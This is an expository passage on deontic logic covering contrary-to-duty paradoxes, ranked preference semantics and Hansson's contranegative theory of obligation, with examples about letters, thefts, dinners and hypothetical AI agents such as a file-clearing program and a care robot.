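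The verdict depends on which alternatives are listed. If the agent can also steal the car, drive it carefully for a while and then return it, this becomes the best alternative that involves stealing, and a thief has a duty to return the car as well as to drive it carefully. Perfectionism therefore still applies after a violation, so an agent that has broken a rule has a duty to do the best it still can, not merely to avoid the worst.

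### The robbery

The Good Samaritan paradox used necessitation to derive O(robbed) from O(robbed ∧ help). One might hope to avoid it by dropping necessitation, but agglomeration alone is enough to cause trouble:

1. O(¬robbed): nobody ought to rob the man.
2. O(robbed ∧ help): it ought to be that a thief has robbed the man and the Samaritan helps him.
3. By agglomeration, O(¬robbed ∧ robbed ∧ help).

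The last line is a duty to do the impossible. The calculation doesn't use ideal alternatives or rankings, so it applies to any logic in which two duties combine into one. In such a logic, a specification that contains the first two lines can't require that all duties be possible to fulfil.

The mistake is in the second line. The robbery is only the circumstance in which the duty arises, so the duty should have the form O(help/robbed). Suppose no robbery is best, a robbery followed by help is second best, and a robbery without help is worst. Then O(¬robbed) and O(help/robbed) are both true, and O(robbed ∧ help) is false.

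O(robbed/robbed) still looks odd. It is true because the man is robbed in all the best alternatives in which he is robbed. Parent notes that logicians have long debated whether "p is obligatory given p" is a reasonable law. Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* makes the formula less strange by treating the condition as a context, meaning a set of facts that the agent regards as settled when it decides what to do. Since the robbery is already settled, O(robbed/robbed) gives the Samaritan nothing to bring about. Likewise, an intrusion detector with the duty O(report/intrusion) would have no reason to leave a port open. It would have one if its programmer added factual detachment, because O(intrusion ∧ report/intrusion) is also true, and after an intrusion the program would derive an unconditional duty that there be an intrusion and a report of it.

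### Gentle murder

Forrester's paradox, in which a killer ought at least to kill gently, is harder because the violation and the duty that follows from it concern the same act. Van der Torre and Tan give the derivation in SDL, where k stands for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently":

1. O(¬k), k → O(g), and k are all true.
2. From the second and third of these formulas, O(g).
3. Killing gently implies killing, so by necessitation, O(k).
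4. O(k) and O(¬k) violate the consistency axiom.

Several popular solutions to other contrary-to-duty cases don't work for Smith's. Some logicians assign the two duties to different times, but as Prakken and Sergot point out, Smith violates one duty and fulfils the other at the same moment. Others treat the condition as a state of affairs and the duty as an act, but in Smith's case both are acts. In other cases both are states, as in a rule that there must be no fence around a holiday cottage, but if there is one, it must be white.

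Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested in 1985 that "ought" applies only to the manner of the killing. On his analysis, some event is a murder, and that event ought to be gentle. It doesn't follow that there ought to be a murder. This resembles Portner's treatment of the Good Samaritan. In a 1991 paper, Goble instead blamed necessitation and proposed a logic without it.

Prakken and Sergot reply that someone who has been told not to kill must be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling. Not killing implies not killing by strangling, so necessitation extends a general prohibition to every specific way of violating it. Without necessitation or some replacement for it, a program forbidden to leak a password would need separate rules against emailing it, posting it online and reading it out over the phone.

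The ranked semantics keeps necessitation and still avoids the contradiction. If not killing is best, killing gently is next and killing cruelly is worst, then O(¬k) and O(g/k) are both true. Necessitation lets us derive O(k/k) from O(g/k), but not O(k), which would contradict O(¬k).

Carrying a duty from one condition to another can create conflicting duties. Van der Torre and Tan want "Smith ought not to kill Jones in the morning" to follow from "Smith ought not to kill Jones", which requires some way of strengthening the condition. Suppose we allow this whenever the agent can still fulfil the duty under the new condition. Since not killing implies not killing gently, O(¬k) gives O(¬g) by necessitation. Smith can kill without killing gently, so we may add the condition k and get O(¬g/k). Together with O(g/k), this requires a killer to kill both gently and not gently.

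Their solution uses two kinds of obligation and applies the rules in a fixed order, so that nobody can weaken a duty first and then add a condition to it. G instead blocks the argument by letting us add a condition only if the condition is permitted. O(¬k) therefore carries over to the morning, provided that some of the best alternatives include a morning, but O(¬g) does not carry over to a killing.

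However, the restriction in G blocks some reasonable inferences. Suppose that Smith also has a duty not to offer anyone a cigarette. Once he has decided to kill, we cannot infer that this duty still applies, because killing is not permitted. A ranking in which the best killing alternative includes offering a cigarette satisfies every axiom of G. Prakken and Sergot argue that a legislator who regulates killings should normally respect the other rules in force. They conclude that even the basic features of contrary-to-duty reasoning require more than the Hansson-Lewis semantics provides. Similarly, an agent that fails to make a backup might have had a separate duty not to read the files, and the logic does not guarantee that this duty still applies after the failure. To preserve it, the designers have to rank alternatives in which the agent does not read the files above otherwise similar ones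 in which it does.

It also matters who decides what is settled. Smith can treat the killing as settled and ask how to do it well, but his choice of context is not legally binding, and O(¬k) is still true. An agent could abuse conditional duties in the same way, by treating a violation it could still avoid as settled and then following the rules for violators. To prevent this, its specification must allow only conditions that the agent can no longer change.

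### Ross's inference survives

Ross's paradox remains, because the new definition still requires q to be true in every member of a selected set. That set now contains the best p-alternatives instead of the ideal alternatives, but the two-line proof of necessitation works the same way. Parent derives necessitation in E, so it holds for every ranking, however incomplete or irregular.

Whenever the agent ought to mail the letter under some condition, it therefore also ought to mail it or burn it under that condition. The inference also undermines the solution to the stolen-car case. O(drive carefully/steal) implies O(drive carefully ∨ run someone over/steal), and a thief can satisfy this duty by running someone over. The defence from the unconditional case still applies, since a thief who fulfils all his conditional duties at once will drive carefully. The objection to it also still applies,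 since an agent might act on the derived duty alone. A logic without the inference needs a different definition of obligation, such as one based on a ranking of single actions.

### The asparagus problem

Conditional obligations are also a natural way to write exceptions. According to one set of table manners, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if the host serves asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. Let f stand for eating with your fingers and a for being served asparagus. The ranked semantics then gives an absurd result:

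1. O(¬f) and O(f/a) are both true.
2. From O(f/a) it follows that O(a → f).
3. By agglomeration and necessitation, O(¬a).

If you ought not to eat with your fingers, but ought to when the host serves asparagus, it follows that there ought to be no asparagus. If the host served asparagus in one of the best alternatives, that alternative would also be one of the best asparagus alternatives, so you would eat with your fingers in it. But you don't eat with your fingers in any of the best alternatives. Every step is valid in E, so no ranking that satisfies both obligations avoids the conclusion.

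The semantics handles exceptions badly because it treats every conflict between a general duty and a conditional one as a contrary-to-duty case. It treats eating asparagus with your fingers as making the best of a bad situation, just as killing gently is. Prakken and Sergot distinguish exceptions from violations by adding a rule to the fence example: if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner with a fence by the sea has done nothing wrong, but an owner with a white fence inland has violated the main rule and must still pay the fine. In G, however, the permission for seaside fences implies that cottages ought not to be by the sea.

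Carlos Alchourrón and others have recommended ranked semantics for duties with exceptions, because in it a duty that holds under one condition need not hold under a stricter one. Prakken and Sergot consider this a mistake, and the asparagus problem supports them. Suppose, for example, that a mail assistant ought not to open attachments but ought to open one if the user asks. Under this semantics, the two rules imply that the user ought not to ask.

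The problem extends to unrelated duties. Suppose you also ought to put your napkin on your lap. Since asparagus is now forbidden, G doesn't let us infer that you still ought to put your napkin on your lap when the host serves asparagus.

A designer can avoid both results by writing the exception into the general rule, which becomes O(¬f/¬a), "don't eat with your fingers if you haven't been served asparagus". Dinners with and without asparagus can then both be among the best alternatives, so asparagus is permitted, and the duty about the napkin applies to both dinners. But the designer must anticipate every exception, and general rules with separate exceptions were attractive because this is difficult.

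### Rankings with no best alternative, and duties that conflict

Lewis rejected the limit assumption because alternatives might improve without end. Suppose the file-clearing agent could make any number of backups, each making the files slightly safer. No alternative is best, so under Bengt Hansson's rule everything is obligatory, including making no backups. The rule that Goble used for SDL avoids this. Danielsson, van Fraassen and Lewis had also proposed rules of this kind. In the rule's conditional form, O(q/p) is true if there is an alternative with both p and q such that q holds in every p-alternative at least as good. Every alternative at least as good as making one backup includes at least one backup, so making at least one is obligatory and making none is not.

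The alternative with a thousand backups is a threshold for making at least a thousand, and the same is true of every other number. So for every number n, the agent has a duty to make at least n backups. This result is better because the agent can fulfil each duty, but it is still strange because the agent can't fulfil them all. In practice, storage runs out and the list of alternatives is finite, so designers are unlikely to meet this problem.

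AI agents are more likely to face conflicting duties. Suppose a care robot has promised to help two patients at the same hour. Helping either one is better than helping neither, but nobody has ranked one patient above the other. On the maximal reading of "best", the robot ought only to help one or the other. On Goble's rule, it ought to help the first and ought to help the second, because each alternative is a threshold for its own duty. It has no duty to help both, because there is no alternative in which it does.

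Goble calls the resulting unconditional logic P. He axiomatized it and proved it complete for the class of all preference rankings, whether or not they compare every pair of worlds. P lacks the consistency axiom and agglomeration but keeps necessitation. Its conditional counterpart, DP, likewise allows obligations to conflict under a condition.

Without agglomeration, we lose inferences that ordinary reasoning depends on. If the agent ought to make a backup or warn the owners, and it ought not to warn them, we want to conclude that it ought to make a backup. That requires us to combine the two duties, which P does not allow.

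Allowing two duties to combine only when they are compatible fails if we keep necessitation, as van der Torre and Tan show in a variant of a puzzle by van Fraassen. Suppose that the robot both ought and ought not to help the first patient. By necessitation, it ought to help the first patient or unplug the second. This duty is compatible with the duty not to help the first patient, so the two combine, and the robot ought to unplug the second patient. The same argument would make any other action obligatory.

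P does not solve the Good Samaritan paradox either. Without agglomeration, O(¬robbed) and O(robbed ∧ help) no longer produce an impossible duty, but O(robbed) still follows from the second formula by necessitation. Writing the duty to help as O(help/robbed) remains the better solution.

The table compares how SDL and the conditional ranked semantics handle the three original paradoxes.

| Paradox | SDL | Conditional ranked semantics |
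|---|---|---|
| Ross | O(mail) implies O(mail ∨ burn) | The inference remains, and it holds under every condition: O(mail/p) implies O(mail ∨ burn/p) |
| Commitment | O(¬steal) implies O(steal → run over), and no formula expresses what a thief ought to do | O(steal → run over) is still true, but O(run over/steal) is false and O(drive carefully/steal) is true |
| Good Samaritan | O(robbed ∧ help) implies O(robbed), which contradicts O(¬robbed) | O(¬robbed) and O(help/robbed) are true together; O(robbed/robbed) is also true, but O(robbed) is not |

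## Can obligation rest on a ranking of actions instead of worlds?

To avoid necessitation, Hansson ranks actions instead of alternatives, and an action's place in the ranking directly determines whether it is a duty. We write p ≥ q when p is at least as good as q, and p > q when p is better. Omissions and combinations such as "mail the letter or burn it" also count as actions, so each has its own place in the ranking. The ranking is transitive and compares every pair of actions. For now we take it as given and leave aside how to obtain it.

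Hansson (1991), in *Norms and Values*, accepts that "wrong" cannot mean the same as any word for value, because calling an action wrong guides conduct in a way that calling it bad does not. Values could still determine duties despite this difference, because the proposal requires only that "wrong" and some word for value apply to exactly the same actions, and words with different meanings can do that.

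### What is better than a duty need not be a duty

The simplest way to connect duties to a ranking is to count whatever is at least as good as a duty as another duty. Hansson calls this property positivity:

- If Op and q ≥ p, then Oq.

This does hold for words such as "good", "best" and "acceptable". If an action is good, anything better is good too. Many philosophers have treated "ought" similarly. In 1903 G. E. Moore held that being morally bound to do something means that doing it produces the greatest possible amount of good, and R. K. Gupta and Franz von Kutschera later equated what ought to be done with what is good.

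Hansson rejects positivity because of two cases. Suppose you have borrowed a car and ought to return it on time. Also washing it and filling the tank would be better, but you have no duty to do that. Or suppose you ought to visit your sick aunt. Visiting her and entering her flat left foot first is exactly as good, so under positivity you would have a duty to enter left foot first.

Hansson's 1991 paper gives a method for constructing many more such cases. The method is to divide any duty into two mutually exclusive ways of fulfilling it, neither of which is obligatory. If you owe Adam money, you can send it with John or pay in some other way. If someone is in danger at sea, you can attempt a rescue at the risk of your life or do everything you can short of that. If one of the two ways is at least as good as "one or the other", positivity makes that way a duty. Under positivity, a file-clearing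 agent that ought to make a backup would also have to write each owner a personal letter about it, if someone thought this would be an improvement.

### Comparing omissions

Hansson's alternative is to compare what happens when the agent fails to act. He calls the property contranegativity:

- If Op and ¬p ≥ ¬q, then Oq.

In words, if p is obligatory and omitting q is at least as bad as omitting p, then q is obligatory. For example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk.

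The car and aunt examples are no longer a problem. You can omit "return the car washed and refuelled" by returning it dirty, which is much less bad than keeping it, and you can omit "visit my aunt, left foot first" by going in right foot first, which is harmless. As long as the ranking gives these milder omissions some weight, neither action becomes obligatory just because it is a more detailed version of a duty.

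Contranegativity may look less natural than positivity, but it is equivalent to a principle about permission that most people would accept at once: what is better than something permitted is itself permitted. Hansson leaves the proof to the reader, and it is short:

1. Suppose that Pp and q ≥ p, but that q is not permitted. Then O¬q.
2. Omitting ¬q amounts to doing q, and omitting ¬p amounts to doing p. Since q ≥ p, contranegativity takes us from O¬q to O¬p.
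3. O¬p contradicts Pp, so q is permitted after all.

By the same reasoning, whatever is worse than something forbidden is also forbidden. All three statements are equivalent, given the usual definitions of permission and prohibition.

The asymmetry between "ought" and "wrong" is therefore deliberate. An action can be too good to be obligatory, as when someone risks his life in a rescue, but Hansson points out that no action is too bad to be wrong. His recipe also doesn't work against prohibitions, because it would require two exclusive actions such that "one or the other" is forbidden although neither is forbidden separately, which are hard to imagine. The equivalent is common with duties. If you ought to visit a sick friend, it doesn't follow that you ought to do so in blue socks, or that you ought to do so in socks of another colour.

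Hansson acknowledges that none of this proves the thesis. He returns to possible counterexamples in his handbook chapter *Alternative Semantics for Deontic Logic* (2013). In one, cutting off all contact with your parents is morally worse than stealing their bicycle pump, but the law prohibits only the theft. He replies that the example mixes two standards, using morality to compare the actions and law to determine which is prohibited.

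In the other, more instructive example, Karen is short of money. She donates monthly to Oxfam and owes a debt to a rich relative. Stopping the donation would have worse consequences than defaulting on the debt, but one may still hold that she ought to repay the debt and has no duty to donate. Hansson replies that we must rank the actions, not their outcomes. Looking back, we would call it bad of Karen not to repay her relative, but probably not bad of her to stop donating.

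This reply saves the principle, but if we rank omissions by how much we would blame someone for them, the ranking already contains most of our judgements about duty, and contranegativity only makes those judgements coherent. If a designer instead ranked an agent's omissions by expected harm, then given a duty to repay the debt, contranegativity would also make the donation a duty, which is the answer Hansson rejects.

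### Where duties begin

Contranegativity extends existing duties to further actions, but it doesn't determine how bad an omission must be before there is a duty at all. For that we need a limit, the value at or below which an action is forbidden. If f is an action with that value, then:

- Op if and only if f ≥ ¬p.

Any rule of this form satisfies contranegativity, because if f ≥ ¬p and ¬p ≥ ¬q, then f ≥ ¬q by transitivity. Hansson also proves the converse for a language with finitely many non-equivalent actions, as long as something is obligatory. The limit is then the highest-ranked omission of a duty.

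Suppose the file-clearing agent's ranking includes three actions, from best to worst: not warning the owners, not making a backup, and wiping the disk. If the limit is "not making a backup", the agent ought to make a backup and ought not to wipe the disk, but it has no duty to warn anyone. Raising the limit to "not warning the owners" would add that duty. The designer can therefore decide how demanding the agent's duties are without changing the ranking, and an agent can do its duty without doing the best it can.

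Hansson's handbook chapter treats forbidding whatever is bad as a rough approximation, citing Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa's observation that some bad acts are within our rights, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait. A ranking can also have more than one limit. Because "must" is stricter than "ought", which is stricter than "should", a designer could place the limit for "must" lower in the ranking, where it generates fewer duties.

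### Each principle has a matching property

Theorem 1, the main result of Hansson's 2002 paper, shows what the ranking must satisfy to yield a given principle about duties. In each row of the table, a transitive ranking that compares every pair has the property on the right for all p and q if and only if every contranegative O satisfies the principle on the left.

| Principle | What it states about duties | Matching property of the ranking |
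|---|---|---|
| Agglomeration | Op ∧ Oq → O(p ∧ q) | p ≥ (p ∨ q) or q ≥ (p ∨ q) |
| Disjunctive division | O(p ∧ q) → Op ∨ Oq | (p ∨ q) ≥ p or (p ∨ q) ≥ q |
| Necessitation | If p implies q, then Op → Oq | If q implies p, then p ≥ q |
| Disjunctive closure | Op ∧ Oq → O(p ∨ q) | p ≥ (p ∧ q) or q ≥ (p ∧ q) |
| Deontic detachment | Op ∧ O(p → q) → Oq | p ≥ q or (¬p ∧ q) ≥ q |

The proof for agglomeration shows how the others work. Agglomeration matches the property that "p or q" is never better than both p and q.

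1. Suppose the ranking has this property, and suppose Op and Oq. Apply the property to the omissions ¬p and ¬q. At least one of them is at least as good as "¬p or ¬q".
2. "¬p or ¬q" is the omission of "p and q". So omitting "p and q" is at least as bad as omitting one of the two duties, and contranegativity gives O(p ∧ q).
3. For the other direction, suppose the ranking lacks the property, so that for some p and q, "p or q" is better than both. Let p be the one that ranks at least as high as the other, and make p the limit.
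4. Then p and q are both forbidden, so O¬p and O¬q. But "p or q" lies above the limit, so there is no duty to avoid it, which means that O(¬p ∧ ¬q) is false. Agglomeration fails.

Steps 3 and 4 show that the theorem concerns all possible limits. If a ranking lacks a property, the corresponding principle fails for some limit, but it may still hold for the limit a designer chose.

Hansson accepts agglomeration and disjunctive division. He calls a ranking interpolative if "p or q" never ranks above both p and q or below both. This property is plausible, and Hansson (2004) proves in *A New Representation Theorem for Contranegative Deontic Logic* that it is necessary and sufficient for the two principles together.

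Disjunctive division is a weaker form of necessitation. If an agent ought to do two things together, at least one of them is also a duty by itself, but the other need not be. Richard Purtill's example, quoted in the handbook chapter, shows the appeal of this weaker principle. A customer who ought to pay for some goods and carry them away can't take them without paying and claim to have kept one of his obligations. Under disjunctive division, paying can be the only separate duty.

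### Three principles that Hansson rejects

Necessitation would require a less specific action to be at least as good as any more specific version of it. This is a strange requirement, since stealing to save your child from starvation is surely better than stealing. Hansson also gives the case of a bank janitor whose boss orders him to fetch a box containing ten million euros and carry it to another branch. The janitor knows that once he is holding the money he will probably run off with it. He ought to fetch the box and deliver it, but it is doubtful whether he ought to fetch it. The ranking can explain the difference, because the janitor can fail to "fetch and deliver" by stealing the money, whereas not fetching the box is safe.

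A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hansson's 2001 book *The Structure of Values and Norms* argues that giving up necessitation entirely is too hasty, because people use it to plan. If I ought to repay a loan tomorrow, and repaying it implies not spending all my money tonight, necessitation lets me conclude that I ought not to spend it all. Contranegativity can partly fill this role, since it gives the same conclusion if spending everything is at least as bad as not repaying the loan. The inference then depends on how bad it is to spend the money as well as on logic. This makes contranegativity more discriminating than necessitation, but it requires a comparison for every preparatory step the agent might have to take.

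Deontic detachment also fits many ordinary inferences. In Hansson's counterexample, you ought to attend a conference and ought not to attend it unannounced, but you have no separate duty to give notice. In the reviewer's example, a church forbids me to fight in the army, and the state requires me either to fight or to perform alternative service. It seems to follow that I ought to perform alternative service, and the reviewer finds it hard to see how to reach this conclusion without necessitation.

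Agglomeration is enough to derive my duty to serve, provided that nobody can both fight and serve. It combines my two duties into a duty not to fight and to either fight or serve, which under that condition is the same as a duty to serve. In the conference case, the same step produces a duty to come and give notice. We can't infer a separate duty to give notice, because you could give notice and then stay away. So without detachment, the conclusion still follows in the reviewer's case but not in Hansson's.

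Hansson's counterexample to disjunctive closure is a parent who ought to feed each of two children but, in his view, has no obligation to "feed one or the other". Before testing this case against contranegativity, we need to see what happens when duties conflict.

### Contranegativity does not prevent conflicts

SDL's consistency axiom, Op → ¬O¬p, has no row in the table because no sensible ranking can guarantee it (Hansson's Observation 4). For any action p, the limit can be set at whichever of p and ¬p ranks higher, or at p if they tie. Both are then forbidden, since neither ranks above the limit, and the agent does something forbidden whatever it does. A designer who wants consistent duties must therefore set the limit low enough that an action and its omission are never both forbidden.

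Hansson's 1990 system ensures consistency by assuming that a set of duties is "obeyable", meaning that at least one alternative contains nothing wrong. He proves that obeyable duties never conflict. His later work deliberately allows conflicts because he wants a logic that can describe moral dilemmas. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had a duty to join the Free French forces in Britain and a duty to stay and care for his mother. In SDL, accepting both duties would imply the absurd conclusion that he also had a duty to become a Nazi collaborator, but this no longer follows once necessitation is dropped.

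However, the two principles that Hansson keeps still spread the damage:

1. Suppose Op and O¬p. By agglomeration, O(p ∧ ¬p).
2. All contradictions are logically equivalent, so O(q ∧ ¬q) for any action q whatever.
3. By disjunctive division, Oq or O¬q.

A single conflict between duties therefore makes every action either obligatory or forbidden. Sartre's student would have either a duty to eat breakfast or a duty not to. This is much better than a duty to do everything, but it still leaves the agent with no optional actions.

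A program that checks for conflicts also needs to test for a duty to do the impossible. If you must pay at least 500 dollars and may not pay more than 300, neither duty is the exact negation of the other, so the consistency axiom doesn't detect the conflict directly. Agglomeration combines the two into a duty to do the impossible, so the test catches every conflict of this kind.

The program can lower the limit once it has found a conflict. Hansson illustrates this with a conversation between a moralist and a spendthrift who owes more than she has. The moralist keeps telling her to pay her debt. She knows she ought to, but wants to know what she should do given that she can't pay it all. A lower limit can drop the duty to pay in full while keeping a duty to pay as much as she can afford, because failing to do that would be worse.

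### Two hungry children

Let p stand for the parent's feeding the older child and q for feeding the younger. Hansson accepts Op and Oq but not O(p ∨ q). We can check whether contranegativity allows him to do so:

1. The parent ought to feed the older child, so Op.
2. Not feeding the older child is at least as good as feeding neither, so ¬p ≥ (¬p ∧ ¬q).
3. Feeding neither is the omission of "feed one or the other".
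4. By contranegativity, O(p ∨ q).

Step 2 is the one to check, because "not feeding the older child" covers both the case in which the younger child eats and the case in which neither does. An interpolative ranking places it somewhere between those two cases, so the step holds on every such ranking in which feeding one child is better than feeding none. Contranegativity then makes "feed one or the other" a duty, and Hansson's counterexample conflicts with his own thesis.

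This doesn't contradict Theorem 1. Disjunctive closure can fail, but only when two omissions are better together than either is alone, and starving two children is not better than starving one. Suppose instead that an agent ought to update a server and ought to update the app that connects to it. Updating only one breaks the connection, while skipping both leaves the old versions working. A limit could then forbid skipping the server update and forbid skipping the app update, but permit skipping both.

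The conflict doesn't depend on the ranking. As with Ross's letter, denying the "or" duty means permitting the agent to do neither, and nobody who accepts Op and Oq would permit the parent to feed neither child. The conference case raises a similar problem. If staying away without notice is forbidden, you ought to come or give notice. You also ought to stay away or give notice, since you ought not to come unannounced. By agglomeration you ought to satisfy both duties, which you can do only by giving notice. To deny that you ought to give notice, Hansson must permit you to stay away silently, even though you ought to come.

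Hansson's handbook chapter comes closest to a reply when it discusses what he calls the revenger's paradox. "John ought not to kill his wife's murderer" is logically equivalent to "John ought to kill only other people or nobody at all", so any logic that treats equivalent sentences alike must accept the second if it accepts the first. Hansson accepts the second as a misleading way of expressing the first. He could give the same answer about the children, because O(p ∨ q) is by definition equivalent to F(¬p ∧ ¬q), "it is forbidden to feed neither child", which is plainly true.

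That answer is reasonable, but it also weakens his case against SDL. O(mail ∨ burn) is equivalent to "it is forbidden to neither mail the letter nor burn it". If leaving the letter on the desk is forbidden, as it surely is for someone who ought to mail it, then O(mail ∨ burn) is also true in Hansson's logic, and a defender of SDL could call it misleading in the same way. SDL derives the formula from O(mail) by logic alone, while Hansson's logic requires a judgement that leaving the letter on the desk is bad enough to be forbidden. The formula is equally unsafe to treat as a task in both logics.

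Disjunctive closure, which Hansson later rejected, is a theorem of his 1990 logic, even though a review on the MaRDI portal describes that logic as very weak. He proves it as the claim that if two actions are wrong, doing both is wrong. The system compares actions relative to an alternative, and he shows that in every alternative at least one of the two wrong actions is at least as good as doing both.

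He was right the first time about the children, and the duty he finds strange is useful when the parent can't fulfil both of the others. Suppose there is only enough food for one child. The Notre Dame reviewer objects that when two conflicting duties are equally strong, keeping one and dropping the other is arbitrary. A lower limit doesn't require that choice, because omissions of equal value fall on the same side of it. If feeding neither child ranks strictly below not feeding a particular one, the limit can lie between them. The parent then has no separate duty to feed the older child or the younger, but still ought to feed one or the other.

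## How can a ranking of whole courses of action rank single actions?

Contranegativity requires a ranking of single actions, which a designer would like to derive from a ranking of whole alternatives. An action such as "make a backup" occurs in several alternatives of different value, so the designer needs a rule that turns those values into a single value for the action.

Hansson studies rules that consider only two of those values, the best and the worst. Let max(p) be the best alternative in which the agent does p, and min(p) the worst. Suppose that an agent with a letter can mail it, keep it on the desk or burn it, and that these alternatives have the values 1, 0 and –1. Any combination of them also counts as an action:

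| Action | Best alternative | Worst alternative | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mail or keep | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Mail or burn | 1 | –1 | 0 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not mail (keep or burn) | 0 | –1 | –½ |
| Burn | –1 | –1 | –1 |

The two simplest rules each use one column. Under maximax, p is at least as good as q if max(p) is at least as good as max(q). Under maximin, p is at least as good as q if min(p) is at least as good as min(q). Hansson regards maximax as extremely risk-taking and maximin as extremely cautious. Suppose a lottery has two tickets and a prize of a million. Under maximin, owning one of the tickets is no better than owning a worthless piece of paper, because the worst outcome is the same.

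### Maximax leads back to ideal alternatives

Let f be an action whose value is the limit, so that p is obligatory if and only if omitting p ranks no higher than f. Maximax then turns out to be an all-worlds semantics:

1. Under maximax, Op means that the best alternative without p is no better than max(f).
2. This is true exactly when every alternative better than max(f) includes p.
3. The alternatives better than max(f) are the same whichever action p we ask about. They form a selected set, and p is obligatory if and only if it occurs in every member of that set.

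The set is non-empty as long as f doesn't occur in any of the best alternatives. Conversely, a designer can reproduce any set of ideal alternatives that leaves at least one alternative out, by ranking its members above the rest and setting the limit at the best of the rest. Maximax therefore validates necessitation. In the letter case, if the limit is "not mail", only mailing is better than max(f), and the agent does "mail or burn" whenever it mails the letter. So ranking single actions doesn't by itself avoid Ross's paradox.

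Maximin has the opposite fault:

1. Under maximin, Op means that the worst alternative without p is no better than min(f).
2. Call an alternative bad if it is no better than min(f). Then p is obligatory if and only if p is missing from at least one bad alternative.
3. If q implies p, then q is missing wherever p is missing. So whenever p is obligatory, every action that implies p is obligatory as well.
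4. A contradiction is missing from every alternative, so the agent has a duty to do the impossible.

Hansson calls the principle in step 3 reverse necessitation. It implies that an agent with a duty to make a backup also has a duty to make a backup and wipe the disk. In the letter example, with the same limit, burning the letter is the only bad alternative. The agent neither mails nor keeps the letter in that alternative, so mailing it and keeping it are both obligatory. Maximin avoids Ross's inference because the agent does "mail or burn" in the bad alternative, so "mail or burn" is not obligatory. But the agent can't fulfil the duties that maximin does produce, since it can't both mail the letter and keep it.

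### Using both the best and the worst

Three of Hansson's rules use both columns without adding them up. Interval maximax compares the best alternatives first and uses the worst to break ties. Interval maximin does the reverse. The doubly maximizing rule counts p as at least as good as q only if p does at least as well on both comparisons. It leaves some pairs of actions unranked, such as "keep" and "mail or burn", because the best alternative under "mail or burn" is better than the best under "keep", but the worst is worse.

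Interval maximin still tends to produce a duty to do the impossible. The agent omits the impossible in every alternative, including the worst one. If the limit is an action that avoids the worst alternative, such as keeping the letter, this omission ranks below the limit and is forbidden.

Combining the tests from the two proofs makes the doubly maximizing rule easier to understand. Call an alternative good if it is better than max(f) and, as before, bad if it is no better than min(f). Then p is obligatory if and only if the agent does p in every good alternative and does not do it in at least one bad alternative. The first condition is the test from SDL, and the second removes duties that the agent fulfils in every bad alternative.

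With the limit at "not mail", mailing is the only good alternative and burning is the only bad one. The agent mails the letter in the good alternative but not in the bad one, so mailing is obligatory. It does "mail or burn" in both, so that is not obligatory. Interval maximax gives the same results for the letter example.

### The weighted rule

Hansson's last rule assigns each alternative a number and takes a weighted average:

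v(p) = δ · (value of the best alternative with p) + (1 – δ) · (value of the worst)

The weight δ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a higher δ makes the rule more optimistic. This rule needs more information than the others because a designer has to judge how much better one alternative is than another, not only which is better.

If δ is ½ and the limit is –½, the last column of the first table gives the values. Not mailing has a value of –½, which is at the limit, so it is forbidden and mailing is obligatory. The only way to neither mail nor burn the letter is to keep it, which has a value of 0, above the limit. So "mail or burn" is not obligatory, and Ross's inference fails.

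The result depends on burning being worse than keeping. Suppose the letter is a routine notice, so that burning it is no worse than keeping it. Burning and keeping then both have the value 0, so not mailing also has the value 0. If the limit is 0, mailing is still obligatory, but keeping the letter is forbidden too, which makes "mail or burn" obligatory. In general, under the weighted rule, Ross's inference fails at some limit only if the added option is worse than doing neither. This fits the intuition behind the paradox, which is strongest when the added option is destructive.

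The stolen car example works similarly. Let the values be 0 for no theft, –2 for a careful theft and –10 for a theft in which the agent injures someone. Let δ be ½ again, and let the limit be –6.

| Action | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | ½(–2) + ½(–10) = –6 | forbidden |
| Steal without injuring anyone | –2 | permitted |
| Steal and injure someone | –10 | forbidden |

The agent ought not to steal. Violating "if you steal, injure someone" means stealing without injuring anyone, which is above the limit, so this conditional is not obligatory. Violating "if you steal, do not injure anyone" means stealing and injuring someone, which is forbidden, so this conditional is obligatory. In SDL, by contrast, both conditionals are obligatory.

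### What the weighted rule permits

The tables also show a drawback of these results. The agent is permitted to keep the letter although it ought to mail it, and to steal carefully although stealing is forbidden. Any numbers that gave these results would also give these permissions, because rejecting a duty to do one thing or another always permits the agent to do neither. This applies to the theft because "if you steal, injure someone" amounts to "don't steal, or injure someone", so rejecting that duty permits stealing without injuring anyone.

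Raising the limit to fix this would create other problems. The limit must be at least –2 to forbid the careful theft. But the agent does "steal or don't steal" whatever it chooses, and that action has the value ½(0) + ½(–10) = –5, so it would be forbidden too. The agent would then be doing something forbidden even if it stole nothing. The designer can avoid this only by raising δ above 0.8. At δ = 0.9, for example, "steal or don't steal" has the value –1, so a limit of –2 forbids careful theft without creating a conflict. But "if you steal, injure someone" is then obligatory again. The letter example has the same problem, except that δ need only exceed ½.

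The duties are also sensitive to small changes in δ. If δ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the limits stay the same, not mailing has the value –0.4 and stealing has the value –5.2. Both are now above their limits, so the agent has no duty to mail the letter and no duty not to steal. A designer must therefore choose δ and the limits together, and the logic provides no way to tell which choice is right.

Catastrophes raise a further difficulty, which matters for an agent that can do a great many things. Suppose the agent could also burn down the building, whatever it does with the letter, and every alternative with a fire has the value –100. The worst alternative is now a fire whether the agent mails the letter or keeps it. With δ = ½, mailing has the value –49.5, and both keeping and not mailing have the value –50. The old limit of –½ would forbid everything. A new limit of –50 restores the duty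 to mail, but since keeping is no better than not mailing, "mail or burn the letter" is also obligatory. When every action has the same worst case, only the best cases distinguish them, so the weighted rule gives the same order as maximax.

One remedy is to leave the fire out of the list of alternatives. Hansson notes that people narrow the alternatives in this way in ordinary moral talk. Someone may say that a drug addict ought to use sterile needles, taking the drug use for granted, and soon afterwards say that he ought not to take drugs at all. But if a designer leaves out the fire, the evaluation doesn't cover arson, and the agent would need a second evaluation, with a longer list, to learn that arson is forbidden.

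### Six representation theorems

A representation theorem states which principles a semantics validates and shows that nothing else is needed to characterize it. Hansson gives one for each of his rules, assuming that the language contains only finitely many non-equivalent actions and making some special provisions for tautologies and contradictions. All six rules validate agglomeration and disjunctive division. They differ as follows:

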